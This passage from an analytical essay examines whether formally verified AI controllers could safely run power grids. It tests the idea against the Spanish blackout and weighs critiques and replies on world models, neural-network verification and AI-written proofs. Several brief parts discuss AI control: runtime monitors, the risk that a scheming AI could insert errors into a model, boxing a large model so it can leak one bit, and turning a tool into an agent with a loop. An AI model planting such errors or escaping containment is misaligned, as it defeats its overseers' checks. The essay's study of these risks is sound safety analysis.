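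Five weeks after the blackout, while investigators were still at work, Dalrymple published a different account, citing experts at Spain's national grid, in which the likely causes were fluctuations in renewable supply and then problems with synchronisation. The panel found a loss of synchronism, but it came at 12:33:19, after the generators had begun to trip. Renewables mattered because of how the rules made them operate. Bialek adds that Spain had more than enough inertia (the stored rotational energy E in the example) and that inertia played no role in the blackout.

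Dalrymple's essay also gave "never let voltage drop below X level" as a sample safety requirement. In Spain the voltage was too high, so a controller could have met that requirement while the cascade was starting.

A requirement about frequency alone would have counted the blackout as a violation, because the frequency did eventually collapse. Whether it could have prevented the blackout depends on the world model. If the model included voltage, reactive power and the points at which generators disconnect, a proof checker should have rejected any controller that allowed this cascade, because the cascade ends in a frequency collapse. If the model contained only supply, demand and rotational energy, like the example above, a controller could have passed the check without preventing the blackout. A runtime monitor that watched only frequency would have had almost no time to act, since the frequency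 fell decisively just two seconds before the peninsula separated.

Spain's official ceiling on transmission voltage, 435 kilovolts, would have been the wrong upper limit to add. Bialek points out that generators were tripping while the voltage was still below it. According to ENTSO-E, many protection settings didn't match the requirements or the needs of the system. An accurate model would have needed the settings that plants actually used and the behaviour of rooftop solar panels that nobody was measuring. Bialek says this is why the causes of many of the trips are still unknown.

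This weakens the claim that the grid is a problem of known physics. Dalrymple's criteria excluded domains where detailed measurements are hard to get, and parts of the Spanish grid seem to fit that description. Software also governs more and more of the grid's behaviour. Solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect through programmable electronics, and engineers don't fully understand the oscillations these electronics can cause.

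Automatically disconnecting customers, a crude form of backup control, worked in the British blackout. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal, it made things worse because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power. A proof that this backup was safe would have been wrong if it had modelled only frequency.

### What researchers have built

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for the first phase of applications, in which teams were to prepare test problems, requirements, data and a route to deployment. They would draft models by hand and get the programme's own tools only in the second phase, which ARIA later cancelled. It would therefore be unfair to expect this work to produce a grid controller that had been proved safe.

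At least one of the nine teams worked on energy. SAGEflex ran at Oxford from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. It studied the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect over the next decade. Small changes in when they use power could replace several large power plants, but a central computer could not easily direct them all. The researchers used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn to make local decisions that work well together. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption", the University of Oxford reported.

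The main result of *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) is a method for training a separate neural network for each device. Each network uses only local measurements and doesn't communicate with the others. The networks are trained on a simulated local grid that includes the physics of power flow, so the method can calculate how a change in each network's decisions would affect the grid. Training of this kind penalises violations of the grid's limits, which makes them less likely but doesn't prove that they won't happen.

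The team also used reinforcement learning to adjust the power limits of processors in AI data centres so that they could supply frequency response, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford. The page doesn't mention a safety proof for either method or a trial on a working grid.

Engineers outside ARIA's programme have tested a similar idea on real equipment. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), a team from Emerald AI, NVIDIA, National Grid and other organisations made a 130-kilowatt cluster of AI processors cut its consumption quickly, and hold it down for longer periods, without disrupting priority jobs. This is good evidence that data centres can help, but a test covers only the conditions tried. The cluster was also small, and replacing the 1 GW in the example would take about 7,700 like it, even if every one switched off completely.

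Learning agents must also improve before proofs become the main obstacle. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of realistic test problems in which several agents rearrange a grid's connections and adjust its generators. Current methods struggled, particularly when each agent could see only part of the grid and had to respect hard physical limits.

Verification is also hard to scale. Engineers measure the size of a grid model in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. *CAREER*, a University of Vermont grant proposal from about 2024, reports that researchers needed up to five hours to verify small problems on a 39-bus grid, and that published work hadn't gone much beyond 1,000 buses. At the time, general-purpose verifiers could handle neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but they couldn't enforce the physics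 of a power network or represent the switching of lines. *CAREER* reports no known use of any of these methods by a power company. Verification tools have improved since, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what is possible now.

For a grid, the verifier has to look for the permitted operating condition in which the neural network performs worst, subject to the grid's equations. One of the proposal's examples is an AI agent that controls voltage by adjusting transformers and switching shunt equipment. The verifier would have to check whether the agent could ever cause a serious voltage violation.

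That question is very relevant to Spain, where operators were switching the reactors by hand. But the proposed research was about steady conditions, in which the grid has settled after each change. The Spanish cascade went from its first large trip to separation in 24 seconds, and a proof that every settled state is safe would not cover most of what went wrong in that time.

### Advice and control

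ARIA's applications call accepted tools that advise human operators as well as controllers that act on their own. These controllers use closed-loop control, in which software measures the grid, acts, measures the effect and acts again without a person approving each step.

Grid companies mostly want AI to advise them. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand, compared with 70% for planning and looking after equipment. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred it to advise. Britain's system operator, NESO, is taking the same approach. Its *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes Volta, a prototype that would support decisions in the control room.

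An AI that advises operators is probably easier to verify than a closed-loop controller. If it proposes a schedule for the next hour, a checker only has to test that schedule against a list of possible failures. A closed-loop controller needs a proof that covers every state it might meet and everything it might do there. Advice might also achieve much of the saving Dalrymple wants, because a good deal of it depends on decisions operators make well in advance, such as how many gas plants to keep running. But advice given during a fast blackout would come too late to stop it. In Britain the frequency fell well below its limit in 15 seconds, and in Spain the decisive trips were a second apart, which left no time for an operator to read a recommendation and act on it.

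### From controlling the grid to securing its connections

Dalrymple left verified software out of the applications strand in the 2024 call because he thought the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, so demonstrating it would change few minds. By November 2025, his preferred demonstration was verified software, the internet firewall. ARIA explained that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for some connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner because he now expected AI to change society sooner, and software can be tested and improved much faster than a grid.

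It is far easier to prove something about a firewall than about a grid, because a firewall's inputs are strings of bits and the world model doesn't have to include weather, turbines or rooftop solar panels. A requirement might be that no message reaches a substation's controls unless an authorised sender signed it. Engineers would still have to assume that the hardware works and that nobody has stolen a sender's key.

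There is also evidence that this kind of verification works, since the verified components in DARPA's HACMS programme withstood attacks on real vehicles. SAGEflex produced no comparable evidence. But HACMS isn't evidence that AI can take over the proving, and its vehicles were much smaller systems than a national grid with decades of old equipment attached.

A verified firewall would protect the grid from intruders. It would have made no difference to the 2019 blackout, which began with a lightning strike, or the 2025 blackout, which began with rising voltage.

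## Objections to guaranteed safe AI, premise by premise

The case for running a grid under a proof of safety rests on four premises:

- The world model can be accurate enough.
- Engineers can verify a neural controller against that model.
- AI can do the modelling and the proving in time to matter.
- People will use the verified systems in place of general-purpose AI.

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most. Speaking in a personal capacity, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, made some of the same points in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overclaim, and turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann replied to both critics in early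 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

### An accurate enough world model

Dickson's central objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail. The proof didn't cover the physics of the landing or a short circuit in the computer running the software. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

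Hatfield-Dodds argued that proving a system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit" and somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Moving the problem can still help, because a power engineer can dispute a written assumption, such as that no more than 1,000 MW will fail at once, but not the weights of a neural network. Asking what could go wrong produces a similar list of assumptions, but it doesn't show whether the controller can cope with all of them.

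Some of the criticism is about a more ambitious proposal than Dalrymple's. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds said would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, extended the approach to money, contracts and voting. One reader complained that Dickson refuted claims like these and then assumed that Dalrymple's proposal was essentially the same. The mix-up is understandable, since Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote Dalrymple's paper.

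Dickson describes the advocates as wanting failure rates of zero, whereas ARIA asks only that the risk stay below a stated limit. This meets the objection that certainty is impossible, but the guarantee still depends on the model. In the energy-store example, one wrong number made the true risk 34 times the limit.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Other readers pointed out that engineers rarely deduce their models from fundamental physics. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice couldn't, in practice, work out how water freezes under pressure. Grid models have the same limitation, so an engineer learns how a solar plant's electronics respond to rising voltage by testing them or asking the manufacturer.

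Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that new physics is unlikely to upset the models, because physicists have explored energies and distances many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects infrastructure. This seems right, but the Spanish blackout involved protection settings that didn't match the requirements and rooftop panels that nobody was measuring, neither of which involves new physics. Dalrymple also said that much of science isn't yet in a form computers can use, and that auditing it all might take thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI help.

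Ammann's better reply was that the model needs to be true but not exact. It might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the model allows everything that could really happen, a proof about the model also holds in reality. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

Ammann applied this to viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a human body for years, whereas the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposed checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

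The same trade-off applies to a grid. If nobody knows how many small generators will trip after a fault, the model can allow for all of them tripping, and the operator can hold enough reserve to cover that. But Dalrymple's economic argument was that operators could save money by holding *less* reserve if they knew exactly which failures the grid would survive. Wide ranges in the model tend to require more reserve, so a controller could be provably safe and still save no money.

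In a short reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models tight enough to prove something worthwhile, and called the whole agenda "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds also argued that planning for a runtime monitor makes no sense if you believe you have a guarantee. This last point is weak, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions and the monitor checks whether they are met.

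The charge of vaporware is harder to dismiss. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The proposed terms required a verified design and several working copies by the end of 2026. A supporter who wanted to take the bet later put the chance of meeting that deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in six months. A lack of attempts isn't evidence that the task is impossible, but a lock is much simpler than a grid.

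Some supporters of the approach acknowledge the difficulty too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in the physical world, points out that a verified program can still act unsafely if its sensors are wrong or its actions don't have the expected effect. Actions fell short of their expected effect in Britain in 2019, when frequency response providers delivered less than they should have.

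Learned models might help where nobody can write the equations by hand. Ammann's example was Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but nobody had proved a limit on its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that agents learn from experience and whose error can be measured, and cites early results suggesting this is feasible. A proof could then include the error as one more source of uncertainty.

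Dickson also raised the problem of how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication backed by tamper-resistant hardware. This could work for a controller's software, but it wouldn't confirm the settings of protection equipment at hundreds of power plants, which somebody would have to inspect. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann still treats the general problem as open.

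Objections from biology apply only partly to grids. Hatfield-Dodds said that about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Engineers designed every generator and transformer on a grid, so the science needed to model it is mostly known. But Dickson argued that measuring the state of a real system is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling it, and this applies to grids too. An accurate enough model is therefore plausible for a modern, well-documented part of a grid, such as a group of batteries and their connections, but is still only a hope for a whole country's grid.

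### Verifying a neural controller

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so a verifier can in principle take a range of possible inputs and calculate the range of possible outputs. But the calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two x's separately has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1. In a network, each layer's overestimated range feeds into the next, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything.

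The verifier can narrow the range by splitting the input. If it splits x into ten equal pieces, the range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 20 measurements instead of one, splitting each into ten pieces makes 10²⁰ combinations. Good verifiers track how quantities are related and split only where necessary, but the computation required still limits what they can handle.

Hatfield-Dodds considers verifying large models hopeless for this reason. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than the tools can usefully handle. Rounding makes verification harder still, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, which can vary between runs on graphics processors. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,008,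 which rounds to 1,010. Hatfield-Dodds said that a proof that treats the model's numbers as exact would be irrelevant to the real model.

Ammann largely agreed, but replied that nobody in the programme was trying to verify a large model. The large model stays in its container and designs the controller, which is an ordinary program or a small network that does one job. Omohundro made the same argument and added that an AI should not act in a dangerous setting if it can't supply something simple enough to prove.

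This answers the objection as Hatfield-Dodds stated it, but even small networks are hard to verify when the proof has to account for the physics of a grid. Researchers have needed hours to verify small problems on a 39-bus grid. Ammann conceded in the 2026 thesis that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". Such a proof would be an explicit formula for the whole system. Ammann instead proposed learned certificates, in which a second network serves the same purpose as V in the energy-store example.

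A learned certificate makes the search easier, but somebody still has to confirm that V never rises on average from *any* permitted state. That calculation runs through the controller, the model of the grid and the certificate network in turn, so the ranges can grow at each stage. Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one, but it can still be demanding. Proving properties of parts of the grid separately would reduce the number of measurements in each check, so the work on combining proofs matters a lot here.

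*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also proves that any finite verifier, however much computing power it has, will fail to certify some highly complex systems that comply with a policy. An older version of this argument relied on the impossibility of predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Omohundro had already answered that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design theirs to be verifiable. The 2026 theorem means that a verifier will sometimes reject a safe controller. This may reduce a grid's performance, but it isn't dangerous as long as the old controls stay in place.

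The simplex design described earlier avoids much of the difficulty, because engineers don't have to prove anything about the main controller and can focus the proof on a simple backup and a fast check. The backup does have to work, and the automatic disconnections in Spain and Portugal are a warning that it might not. Even so, this design seems the most promising way to put a neural network in charge of part of a grid.

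### Modelling and proving in time

Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, but doubted that it would help enough with the earlier steps of writing the model and the specification. An artificial general intelligence, by the usual definition, would be about as good as a human expert, and human experts had already spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology without getting close to what the proofs would need. Dickson concluded that only a superintelligence might help enough, and that it would arrive too late.

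In his reply, Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. The forecast has held up very well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, a goal mathematicians had been working towards together since 2024. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

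Proofs about software have advanced just as quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. This comparison slightly overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program won't crash. But human teams couldn't have covered 123 libraries if each had taken anything like as much work as seL4.

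Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted these tests automatically into statements to prove. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

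So Claude started with a specification that took almost no work to write and a model that was nearly as easy to get. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and manufacturers build chips to match it. A grid also has some ready-made requirements, such as keeping the frequency above 49.5 Hz, but it has no equivalent of the manual. Many Spanish power plants, for example, didn't follow the common rules about when to disconnect.

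People who sell and teach these methods make the same point about software. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles, who is very optimistic about the field, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

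Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that you have to state a property before you can verify it, and that a given tool can't express every property. TLA+ is a language for describing how systems behave over time. Its requirements concern one sequence of states at a time, for example that two traffic lights are never green together. It has no direct way to state Dalrymple's definition of harm, which compares two sequences and puts a probability on the difference. ARIA's theory teams are designing new languages partly to express requirements of this kind, and AI's skill at writing proofs in Lean or Rocq doesn't supply those languages.

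AI can help with modelling as well. Ammann expected assistants to suggest parts of a model, or to produce surprising counterexamples that help people notice what they forgot. But Ammann didn't want to automate modelling fully, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then put errors into the model, which everything else depends on. Human auditors would still have to read the result. If AI drafts models a thousand times faster, the auditors become the bottleneck, and it is hard to see how proof search would help them much.

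The meaning of "in time" has also changed. In 2022 Dalrymple expected the work to take five to ten years, and Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, told him 30 to 60. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that even his own estimate now looks too slow for the original purpose of preventing dangerous superintelligence, because the method would have to be ready already. Grids have no such deadline, because they will still need balancing in 2032 and a verified controller would be useful whenever it arrived.

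Proof search is no longer the main reason for doubt. Dickson's argument about models and specifications still largely holds after two years of major progress, because that progress was in proof search, which Dickson had already conceded.

### Choosing verified systems over general AI

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects to the idea that society could do this *instead of* building generally capable AI. Explicit software won't beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using machine learning for them, and its risks will remain.

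*The Singapore Consensus* notes that a physicist who has discovered an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually write it down as a program, but can't write down how to recognise their own mother. The document treats this limit as a possible safety benefit, since an AI that has to express its knowledge as verified code can pass on only part of it. The same limit is also a commercial handicap, though probably less of one for grid balancing, which looks much more like steering a rocket.

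Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that AI tools don't stay tools, because a trivial program can turn a capable one into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best for a robot and have it write the answer as commands. The program then sends the commands to the robot, reports back what happened and asks again, in a loop.

This is a good argument against relying on a general-purpose model to remain passive. It doesn't apply to a narrow controller that turns grid measurements into battery settings, because nobody can ask it an open-ended question, but it does apply to the large model that designed the controller. Whoever holds that model could run it in a loop somewhere else, and a proof about the controller wouldn't stop them.

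Dalrymple responded by proposing to isolate the large model and require it to prove that each of its answers is the only correct one. Ammann explained that the model then controls only whether it answers, so it can pass on at most one bit of information.

The drawback is that few tasks fit. Dalrymple estimates that those that do account for 5% to 12% of GDP, which he told The Cognitive Revolution is much less than unrestricted AI could offer. He didn't explain how he reached the figure. It also measures the tasks' present output, and AI would add a fraction of that. If AI made them 20% more productive, the gain would be 1% to 2.4% of GDP. That is a lot of money, but a company or country that expected far more from general AI wouldn't voluntarily settle for it.

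Not all verified systems need unique answers, so the estimate isn't an upper limit on what verification can do. Ammann argued that many narrow applications could add up to something fairly general, because the same workflow would produce all of them, but also said the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains such as grids when discussing feasibility, but talk about needing rigorous guarantees for advanced AI in general when discussing importance.

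The complaint was fair when the plan was for the whole world to use AI this way. That plan has been dropped, and Ammann's programme now depends only on the weaker premise that some organisations will want verified systems alongside other kinds of AI. A verified grid controller competes with the software and people already running the grid, not with chatbots. It has to save enough money or prevent enough blackouts to justify replacing some of what they do.
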